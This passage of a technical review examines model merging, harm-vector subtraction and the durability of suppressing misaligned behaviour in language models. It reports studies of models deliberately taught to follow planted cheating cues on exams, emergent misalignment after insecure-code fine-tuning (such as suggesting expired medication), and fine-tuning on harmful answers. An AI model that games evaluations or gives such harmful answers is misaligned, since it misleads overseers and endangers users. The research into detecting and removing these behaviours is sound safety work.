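*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network for each trade-off. Its agents couldn't see the rewards and had to infer them from the preferences of two or more teachers. In a simulated running task, for example, one teacher preferred speed and another preferred a slow gait that used little energy. The method learned a reward model for each teacher and trained six policies on different weightings of these models. Of the methods tested, it came closest to agents trained on the teachers' true rewards.

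A single policy trained on the plain average of the learned rewards made little progress in any of the four environments. This is limited evidence that averaging rewards is a poor way to compromise, because the evaluation credited each teacher with the best policy in the set, which favours a method with six policies over a method with one. The six policies also learned from each other's recorded experience, and Adikari and colleagues found that removing this shared record hurt performance more than removing any other component they tested. Sharing experience between policies for different trade-offs can therefore improve them a great deal, even when they share no weights.

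### When merging makes the model worse

Results are much less encouraging for some models trained with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether an answer is right. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of publicly available models that others had trained this way. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model scored 71.5%.

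| Pair | Separate models (%) | Weights averaged (%) | Task arithmetic (%) | SAR-Merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, models 1 and 2 | 72.5 and 80.1 | 63.0 | 54.3 | 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, models 1 and 3 | 72.5 and 77.6 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, models 2 and 3 | 80.1 and 77.6 | 60.8 | 46.7 | 68.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.5 and 45.5 | 71.9 | 71.3 | not tested |

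For all three reinforcement-learning pairs, each of the five existing merging methods produced a model that scored below the base model on both MATH and easier school problems.

Conflicting objectives probably don't explain the failure, because all these models were trained to get mathematics right. Two models that had fully optimized the same reward with the same penalty would have the same policy, so mixing their log-probabilities would change nothing. Their weights could still differ, since many settings of the weights can produce the same policy. These models were trained with different algorithms and scored differently, so they weren't that close to a common optimum. Even so, the failure seems to arise in the step from outputs to weights, where the theory offers no guarantee.

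Wu and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of the weight changes from reinforcement learning, which left between 47% and 86% of the weights effectively unchanged, compared with 2% to 60% for supervised fine-tuning. They argue that each reinforcement-learning run finds its own narrow shortcut, in a direction nearly orthogonal to the others, and that averaging disrupts these shortcuts. When they plotted the internal activity of the 1.5-billion-weight models in two dimensions, the merged reinforcement-learning model fell in an unstable region between the models it was made from, while the merged supervised model lay on a smooth ridge.

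Near-orthogonality can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's task vectors are also nearly orthogonal and combine well. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also isn't matched, because Wu and colleagues used whatever checkpoints were public, and one of the two supervised models was much worse than its base. In the 1.5-billion-weight models, most merging methods left the supervised pair's MATH accuracy well below the average of the two original models, whereas merged reinforcement-learning models stayed far above their base.

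Merging a mathematics model and a coding model by task arithmetic failed in a more surprising way. Separately, the models solved 33% and 37% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. The merged model solved only 12%, although fewer than 2% of the weights had changed in opposite directions. These measurements may be unreliable, because the coding model solved 57% of the competition problems but only 5% of the much easier school problems, which suggests that the scoring sometimes missed answers in an unexpected format.

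To fix this, Wu and colleagues propose SAR-Merging, which adds the two models' changes to a weight if they have the same sign. If the signs differ, it keeps the change from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It also deletes some of the smaller changes that only one model made and enlarges those that remain. The method recovered much of the lost accuracy, and removing the sensitivity rule lowered the first pair's MATH score by about seven points. However, all three repaired merges scored below the base model on MATH.

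### Sparse and uneven updates in agents

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* with three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training had changed 3.2% of the weights in the agent that learned to write code, 46.2% in the one that learned to use software tools and 54.3% in the one that learned to handle long documents.

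They attribute the losses from merging to dilution. When only one of three agents has changed a weight, averaging the three cuts that change to a third. To test this, they added only the changes unique to one agent to the base model. Performance improved in that agent's own domain and hardly suffered in the others. Shrinking the same changes to a third removed much of the gain.

For the coding agent, these unshared changes covered only about 0.2% of the network's weights. This is some of the better evidence that a trained behaviour can depend on a small, identifiable part of a network. But that part consists of weights the other two agents did not change, so comparing the coding agent with a different pair would identify a different part.

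Their RAM+ method, one of the two that McClendon used on AppWorld, enlarges the unshared changes, here by up to 20%. The simpler RAM method leaves them at their original size. The table shows the average of the four scores that Yuan and colleagues report for each domain.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Specialist in that domain | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
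| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

Even plain task arithmetic beat the base model in every domain, although it kept only about a third of the specialist's gain in tool use. Task vectors from reinforcement learning can therefore combine. Wu and colleagues suggest that these agents were easier to merge because their updates were relatively dense. Two of the agents did have relatively dense updates, but the coding agent changed a smaller share of its weights than any model in Wu and colleagues' study, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the difference in how easily the models merged.

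The merged models' apparent advantage over the specialists should be treated with some caution. On one of the four tool-use tests, RAM+ scored 70.8% and the specialist 58.3%, which match 17 and 14 right answers out of 24, so the gap may be only three answers. The coding result is also hard to attribute to the coding agent's vector, because the long-document agent did just as well at coding, averaging 40.8.

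In the AppWorld comparison, merged agents completed about as many tasks as a jointly trained one, which also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't rule out merging. But skills such as coding and tool use mostly apply to different prompts, so combining them is more like combining image tasks than balancing two rewards that apply to the same response.

### Two objectives or two tendencies?

When a model halfway between two others earns an intermediate amount of each reward, it is tempting to conclude that it contains both objectives at half strength. The mathematics gives little support for this. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

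r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

so every policy is exactly optimal for some reward, whatever happens inside the network. A model that adds an exclamation mark to every sentence out of habit is optimal for a reward that favours exclamation marks. Like the behavioural objective that even a bottle cap has, a reward of this kind describes outputs and is no evidence of an internal goal. The rule for mixing log-probabilities applies just as well to two habits as to two goals.

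Tests in new situations could tell them apart. Suppose the walking humanoids trained only on flat ground, where speeding up would gain 1 unit of velocity and add 3 units of squared effort. With α = 0.5, the reward would change by 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the humanoid should keep its pace. On a downhill slope where speeding up adds only 1.5 units of squared effort, the change would be 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25, so a humanoid that weighs speed against effort should go faster. The cautious humanoid, with α = 1, should still keep its pace on the slope, because speeding up would lower its reward by 0.5.

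An interpolated humanoid that had only acquired an intermediate gait would not be expected to speed up on the slope. If it didn't speed up, researchers would need to check that it could walk faster there, since a loss of skill could look the same. They could then vary the slope and test whether the angle at which it sped up changed with the interpolation coefficient. If it traded speed against effort at a consistent rate in conditions absent from training, that would be much better evidence of two objectives than a smooth curve on terrain it was trained on.

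The experiments on rewards don't go this far. Rame and colleagues scored their models on test examples from the tasks they had trained on, although they name goal misgeneralization as a risk. Hamidieh and colleagues varied the reward but kept the training prompts fixed, and leave new kinds of prompts to future work.

Success on the slope would still not show that speed and effort depend on separate parts of the network. If the risky and cautious humanoids each behaved optimally downhill, mixing their log-probabilities would also produce the right compromise there, because the formula applies to each situation separately. If the network's outputs were nearly linear in its weights, interpolating the weights would then pass the test, even if both objectives depended on all the same weights.

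## Does subtracting a behaviour's vector remove a goal and leave the skills?

No experiment in this section shows that subtracting a behaviour's vector removes a goal and leaves the skills. Subtraction can make a chat model answer fewer harmful requests with a small loss of ability, but researchers haven't checked whether it changes what the model pursues or whether the behaviour would come back. Work with other training methods suggests that a suppressed ability often stays in the network.

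### A test for a separable goal

Suppose researchers subtract a coin-seeking vector from an agent that collects coins. To conclude that they have removed a separate goal, they would need five results:

- The agent stops pursuing coins, including in situations that the fine-tuning data never covered.
- Its skills survive, especially those it used to reach coins.
- A matched control vector has neither effect. A random vector of the same length is the minimum. A better control comes from fine-tuning on similar data without the coin-seeking.
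- Coin-seeking doesn't return after brief training on something unrelated.
- The reverse edit also works, so that another vector changes the agent's skills while it keeps trying to reach coins.

Coin-seeking might be more fragile than the skills, in which case any moderate damage would remove it first, even if both used the same weights. The reverse edit matters because if it damages the skills and spares the goal, the goal's fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists apply the same reasoning to brain injuries and call this pattern a double dissociation.

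The following invented results would pass. The coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so an agent that isn't seeking it should set off towards it half the time.

| Agent | Sets off towards the coin (%) | Gets past obstacles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 95 |
| Coin vector subtracted | 50 | 94 |
| Control vector subtracted | 91 | 94 |
| Coin vector subtracted, then unrelated training | 51 | 95 |
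| Jumping vector subtracted | 90 | 30 |

A score of 10% in the second row would mean avoidance instead of indifference. Recording which way the agent first heads separates its goal from its skill in reaching it.

### Harm vectors in chat models

The closest equivalent of this experiment in language models is subtracting a harm vector. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a chat model on dangerous questions paired with harmful answers, then subtracted the chat model's original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the harm vector. They trimmed this vector as TIES does, keeping the largest 10% of its entries, and subtracted a multiple of it from the model they wanted to make safer. Their full method has a second step, which shifts the model's activations towards those produced by safe answers, without changing the weights.

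They tested two chat models and three models fine-tuned for mathematics or code on five sets of harmful requests. GPT-4 judged which answers were unsafe. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the five sets.

| Model | Original (%) | Whole vector subtracted (%) | Trimmed vector subtracted (%) | Trimmed vector and activity shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 25.3 | 25.9 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
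| Mistral chat | 53.1 | 55.1 | 41.7 | 30.3 |
| WizardMath | 71.7 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| LlamaMath | 47.3 | 31.4 | 21.1 | 14.9 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 77.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 |

The trimmed vector halved unsafe answers from Llama 2 and cut Mistral's by about a fifth. The whole vector helped neither model, and slightly raised the share of unsafe answers in nine of ten comparisons. That would make sense if the small entries mostly held other effects of the fine-tuning. Damirchi and colleagues similarly found that a toxicity vector contains a lot besides toxicity. But the whole vector worked about as well as the trimmed one on WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca, so trimming doesn't reliably isolate the harmful part.

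The reduction extends beyond the training questions, though not very far. The harm vector was built from questions and answers in NicheHazardQA, one of the five test sets. Llama 2's unsafe answers fell from 31.6% to 9.6% on that set, but they also fell from 24.0% to 9.0% on HarmfulQA, which was not used to build the vector. On Mistral, NicheHazardQA had the smallest relative fall of the five. All five sets consist of requests for harmful content, so even the new questions present a familiar kind of situation.

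The models lost little ability. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the full method lowered Llama 2's score from 46.9% to 45.6% and Mistral's from 62.0% to 60.1%, and subtracting the trimmed vector alone gave nearly the same scores. WizardMath's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.0% to 81.0%. Hazra and colleagues describe this as no degradation, which slightly overstates the result. MMLU scores fell much further when the researchers kept more than 10% of the vector's entries.

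A model can also look safer by refusing everything, so they measured refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. With the full method, refusals fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama 2 and rose from 5.2% to 5.7% for Mistral. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply refusing everything, but the result may be due to the activity shift.

It is less clear what the vector contains. Llama 2 chat had already learned to refuse dangerous requests, and it presumably knew enough from pre-training to answer many of them. Fine-tuning it on harmful answers mainly has to stop it refusing, so subtracting the vector may strengthen refusal without removing a goal of causing harm, which the model may never have had. The ability tests also use different prompts from the harm tests, so a vector that affects only some kinds of input, as weight disentanglement requires, could pass both without separating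 a goal from skills.

Hazra and colleagues changed a single harmless fact in Llama 2, which raised its average share of unsafe answers to 29.2%. They then subtracted the trimmed vector from only the edited layer and the layers next to it, and the average fell to 9.4%. This shows that these layers can influence harmful answers, but not that the network stores the tendency there. They chose the layers because the new fact was there, and changing a few layers alters everything that later layers receive.

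In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe on newer chat models. They also trimmed the vector to its largest entries, then added a reward model that guides each token towards empathetic and truthful answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers with only the harm vector subtracted and with the full method. The starting point is the chat model with a prompt that lists the desired qualities.

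| Set of harmful or sensitive requests | Mistral, start (%) | Mistral, vector (%) | Mistral, full method (%) | Llama 3, start (%) | Llama 3, vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 50 | 39 | 31 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| NicheHazardQA | 28 | 16 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 18 | 15 | 10 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| HarmEval | 28 | 15 | 6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| ProsocialBench | 19 | 17 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Llama 3 already gave so few unsafe answers that subtracting the vector had almost nothing to remove. Subtracting it made Mistral safer on every set, but unevenly. On PKU-SafeRLHF, unsafe answers about self-harm and dangerous behaviour rose from 20% to 30%, while those about misinformation and extremism fell from 43% to 30%. Each category has only a few dozen questions, so some of this is noise, but the pattern fits poorly with the idea that the vector weakens a single harmful objective everywhere.

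The full method hardly changed general ability. MMLU scores went from 68.4% to 68.3% on Llama 3 and stayed at 62.6% on Mistral. Banerjee and colleagues also scored answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, empathy and two similar qualities. With the vector alone, the combined score fell slightly on three of the five sets for Llama 3 and rose slightly on all five for Mistral.

Neither paper's baselines include a matched control vector. The original GPT-2 experiments included a random vector, which left toxicity unchanged, but a better control here would be a vector from fine-tuning the chat model on ordinary questions and answers of the same length and format. Without that control, some of the reduction could come from subtracting the general effects of fine-tuning.

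### How long suppression lasts

Developers often continue to train a model after fixing a fault in it, and the later training may undo the fix. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, using models they had deliberately taught to misbehave. Their main comparisons cover retraining methods and don't include subtracting a task vector, but the results still give a standard that subtraction would have to meet.

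One set of models learned to cheat on multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers added cues that named a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen that answer. After training on 2,000 examples, most of them with a cue, the models usually followed the cue when there was one and otherwise answered normally.

They then tried to suppress the cheating with 1,000 new questions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on correct worked answers to questions with cues. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the cheating examples. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question, rewarded the right answer and penalized the planted one. Their own method, PEARL, extends GRPO by sometimes starting the model partway through a cheating answer and rewarding it for recovering. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from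 OpenAI. The cue-following rate counts only questions the model got right without the cue.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Correct without cue (%) | Correct with cue (%) | Follows cue (%) | Follows cue after unrelated training (%) | Follows cue after more training on cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 57.5 | 43.0 | 26.1 | – | – |
| Taught to cheat | 45.5 | 14.0 | 70.3 | – | – |
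| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 51.1 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 50.8 | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 55.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 | 31.8 | 44.7 | – | – |

The unrelated training, on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, roughly doubled the rate of cheating for all three methods that had worked, though the rate stayed well below the original model's 26.1%.

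Training on 2,000 cheating examples brought back much more cheating. But about as many examples had originally produced a cheating rate of 70%, so the suppressed models were, if anything, slower to learn to cheat the second time. If suppression had only hidden an intact behaviour, one might expect the models to relearn it faster. This is weak evidence, because the two rounds may have used different training settings.

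A low rate of misbehaviour doesn't mean that a model has kept its skills. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, gradient ascent cut the rate of following the cue to 0.6%, but the model also lost the ability to answer questions with cues, getting only 0.7% of them right. GRPO also went wrong on this model, leaving it with a cheating rate of 74.8% and an accuracy of 25.1% on questions without cues. The unrelated reasoning training then lowered the cheating rate to 5.2% and doubled the accuracy. Unrelated training can therefore repair a damaged model as well as undo a successful edit.

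For a second set of models, He and colleagues used emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. No cue triggers this behaviour, so they had to suppress it with 500 general safety examples.

| Method | Misaligned after suppression (%) | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8 | 14.8 |
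| GRPO | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | below 2 |

Here, unrelated reasoning training hardly changed the rate of misalignment. PEARL's advantage was largest on this broad behaviour, which suggests that practice at recovering from many kinds of bad answer makes suppression more durable. But on Qwen3-4B, plain supervised fine-tuning withstood heavy retraining on cheating better than PEARL did, probably because the fine-tuning examples dealt directly with the cue.

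Even PEARL's results don't show what the models pursue. In the cheating experiment, the cue always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well either by ignoring the cue or by learning to avoid the answer it named. Testing the models with cues that name the right answer would distinguish these explanations, because only a model that avoids the named answer should do worse on those questions.

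Continued suppression after unrelated training is also weak evidence that the edit removed the behaviour's source. If a network is nearly linear in its weights, a later weight change u alters the suppressed behaviour by about u·g, where g is the behaviour's gradient. For unrelated training, u·g is usually close to zero, so the behaviour would stay suppressed whether the edit had deleted its source or merely outweighed it.

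### Whether the ability survives

The difference between deleting a behaviour and outweighing it is visible inside the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium before and after training it to be less toxic with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

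They first looked for the source of the toxicity. Part of each layer in GPT-2 adds up thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. A vector multiplied by a large number makes certain words more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the network's internal activity, then picked the 128 fixed vectors closest to the classifier's direction. Many of them promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting one such vector from the network's activity in the last layer lowered the network's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which is some evidence that the vector contributes to the toxicity.

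DPO lowered the score to 0.208, with little change in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. Yet the toxic vectors remained almost unchanged, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset in the activity reaching those vectors, which now triggered them less often.

As a toy example, suppose a unit adds abuse to the output with strength h − 1 when an internal signal h is above 1, and none otherwise. A mildly provocative prompt gives h = 1.5, so the strength is 0.5. If training lowers h by 0.7, the signal falls to 0.8 and the abuse disappears. But for a more provocative prompt with h = 2.5, the same shift only lowers the signal to 1.8, so the unit still adds abuse with strength 0.8. Someone who tested only mild prompts would conclude that the abuse had been completely removed.

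Lee and colleagues confirmed their account with a small edit to the trained model that brought the toxicity score back to 0.458 without worsening its predictions on Wikipedia text. They suspect that DPO leaves the mechanism for toxic output in place because it discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Fine-tuning without that restraint might make larger and more local changes.

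The weight change from DPO is itself a task vector, and adding it lowered toxicity without deleting what produced the toxicity. Subtracting a harm vector probably has the same problem. The vector contains only what fine-tuning on harmful answers changed. Knowledge the chat model already had from pre-training is in the weights both before and after that fine-tuning, so it cancels when the vector is computed. Subtracting the vector therefore can't simply remove that knowledge, though it could damage it or make the model less likely to use it.

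Unlearning benchmarks are a stricter test of removal because they test whether a model still has specific information. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with about seven billion weights on news articles or the Harry Potter books, then tried to make them forget part of this material. For comparison, they trained a model without that part. To apply task arithmetic, they trained the fine-tuned model further on the part to be forgotten until it overfitted, then subtracted the resulting change in weights.

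The table gives three scores based on the overlap between the model's words and the correct ones. They cover reciting the text, answering questions about it, and answering questions about related material that the model should keep.

| Material and model | Recitation | Questions about the text | Questions on material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, task vector subtracted | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
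| News, output subtraction | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| News, never trained on the text | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books, task vector subtracted | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Books, output subtraction | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Books, never trained on the text | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

Subtracting the task vector removed almost nothing. A separate test that tries to detect whether a text was in the training data gave the same result before and after the edit, for both news and books. The paper's introduction says that task vectors are especially effective at removing memorized material and that they sharply reduce the model's usefulness, but its results support neither claim.

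A likely reason is that negation works poorly on something a model already does reliably. The model could already recite the books almost perfectly, which left little error for further training to correct, so that training may have produced only a short vector. The paper's formula also subtracts the vector with a coefficient of 1, and a larger coefficient might have had a stronger effect.

Output subtraction uses the same overfitted model, but it subtracts the change in the model's word probabilities instead of the change in its weights. It cut recitation of the books from 99.8 to 18.0, so the overfitted model did contain useful information about what to suppress. But the score on questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, so the model kept most of what it knew about them. On news, the method reduced both recitation and the question score, but it also removed about half of the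 knowledge the model should have kept.

Gradient ascent completely erased recitation and knowledge in both cases, but it also cut to zero the score on material the model was supposed to retain. None of the eight methods in *MUSE* came close on all measures to the model that had never seen the text.

### Which parts of the test are still missing

The main experiments in these studies cover the following parts of the test for a separable goal.

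| Study and edit | New situations | Skills | Matched control vector | Unrelated training | Reverse edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues, harm vector | New harmful questions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues, harm vector | New harmful questions | Full method only | No | No | No |
| He and colleagues, retraining | Held-out questions | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | No |
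| Lee and colleagues, DPO for toxicity | A different kind of prompt | Wikipedia text only | Not applicable | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, unlearning a text | No | Related knowledge | No | No | No |

None of the papers tests the reverse edit, but *Safety Arithmetic* hints at how it might turn out. LlamaMath and EvolCodeAlpaca, versions of Llama 2 with extra training in mathematics and code, gave unsafe answers to 47% and 78% of the harmful requests, compared with 25% for the chat model. If they started from the chat model, training in a skill greatly weakened its tendency to refuse. But they may have started from a version that never learned to refuse, in which case the comparison means little. The single-fact edits give a clearer comparison because they did start from the chat model, and even they raised the average rate of unsafe answers by four points. The tendency to refuse therefore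 doesn't seem to stay fixed when other parts of the network change.

### Moving behaviour from one model to another

Addition allows a different approach to the same question. If a goal were a separable part, researchers should be able to put it into a model that has different skills. *Chat Vector* (2023) uses this kind of sum to give a model the ability to follow instructions. It subtracts a base model's weights from those of its chat version, then adds the difference to a copy of the base model that has had further training in another language:

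θ_new = θ_language + (θ_chat − θ_0)

When this works, the new model should answer questions in the second language despite having had no chat training in that language. As in the earlier analogies, the chat vector supplies a way of responding and the other model supplies the language. The same kind of addition could also transfer a habit of reasoning step by step.

Hazra and colleagues measured such a transfer with the harm vectors, which they made from chat models and subtracted from models trained separately in mathematics or code. Subtracting the trimmed vector reduced unsafe answers by about 20 to 26 percentage points on average, and the full method changed mathematics scores by no more than a point. A weight change can therefore keep its effect in a model with different skills, provided the two models share a base.

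It is harder to say whether a goal has moved. A base model often has the knowledge to answer a question but continues the text instead. Adding a chat vector might give the model the goal of helping the user, or it might only make the model produce text that looks like an answer, with a polite opening, a list of steps and a place to stop. Both would lead to the same response on ordinary questions.

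A helpful style and the aim of helping lead to different answers when the usual format wouldn't help. Suppose a user asks for three steps to relight a boiler and mentions that the kitchen smells of gas. A model with only the style would give three tidy steps, while a model that aimed to help would tell the user to get out and call the gas company. If the transferred vector produced the second response in many such cases, across topics that the chat training hadn't covered, this would be evidence of more than style.

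Here too, researchers could run a control by fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on conversations in which every reply is well formed but answers a different user's question. Adding the resulting vector to the target model would transfer the format without the helpfulness. If the target model then followed ordinary instructions as well as it does with the real chat vector, the real vector had mostly transferred a style, and the rest of the performance came from the target model's own knowledge.

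A similar control would help with reasoning. If adding a vector makes a model more accurate at mathematics, the model may have acquired new mathematical knowledge, or it may just write out more of its working and make fewer slips. The second is a change in how the model uses abilities it already has, which is closer to a tendency than a skill but still far from a goal.

### How much one weight difference carries

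Emergent misalignment shows that a single weight difference can change behaviour well beyond what its training data covers. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code suggested expired medication to a bored user. Under perfect weight disentanglement, a vector trained on code would not affect the model's response to such a prompt.

This breadth makes a goal more plausible, since a goal should apply across kinds of input. But the model still gave acceptable answers to about 70% of the open-ended questions, which a system that consistently pursued harm would not do. Zhang and colleagues also found that harmlessness scores after narrow fine-tuning could range from 73 to 99, depending on the question.

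Some of these differences existed before fine-tuning. On two large sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the scores of misaligned models and those of the pre-trained model. The network's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. The outcome therefore depends on the pre-trained network as well as the weight difference, which is a problem for any account that treats the vector as a self-contained goal.

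One of their datasets is close to the matched control that the harm-vector studies lack. They fine-tuned one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and another on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, so learning to give bad answers evidently doesn't explain the whole effect. Part of it may come from forgetting earlier safety training, which almost any further fine-tuning can cause.

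Zhang and colleagues then measured how fine-tuning shifted the network's activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The two shifts were moderately to highly similar. At the last token of each prompt, they were more similar for test prompts whose activity had overlapped more with that of the training prompts before fine-tuning. This is roughly what we would expect if prompts share internal directions and a change along those directions affects all of them. Such a change doesn't require a new objective, although a new objective could also work this way.

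Subtracting a misalignment vector from the model it came from would only restore the original model. Researchers would learn more by taking the vector from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and subtracting it from one that became misaligned through training on insecure code. The difference between the vectors for upvoted and downvoted chemistry answers could serve as a control, since it leaves out whatever the two fine-tuning runs have in common. If subtracting either vector restored good behaviour on unfamiliar questions without changing the model's coding ability, the different kinds of narrow training would share a component that researchers could remove separately from the skill.
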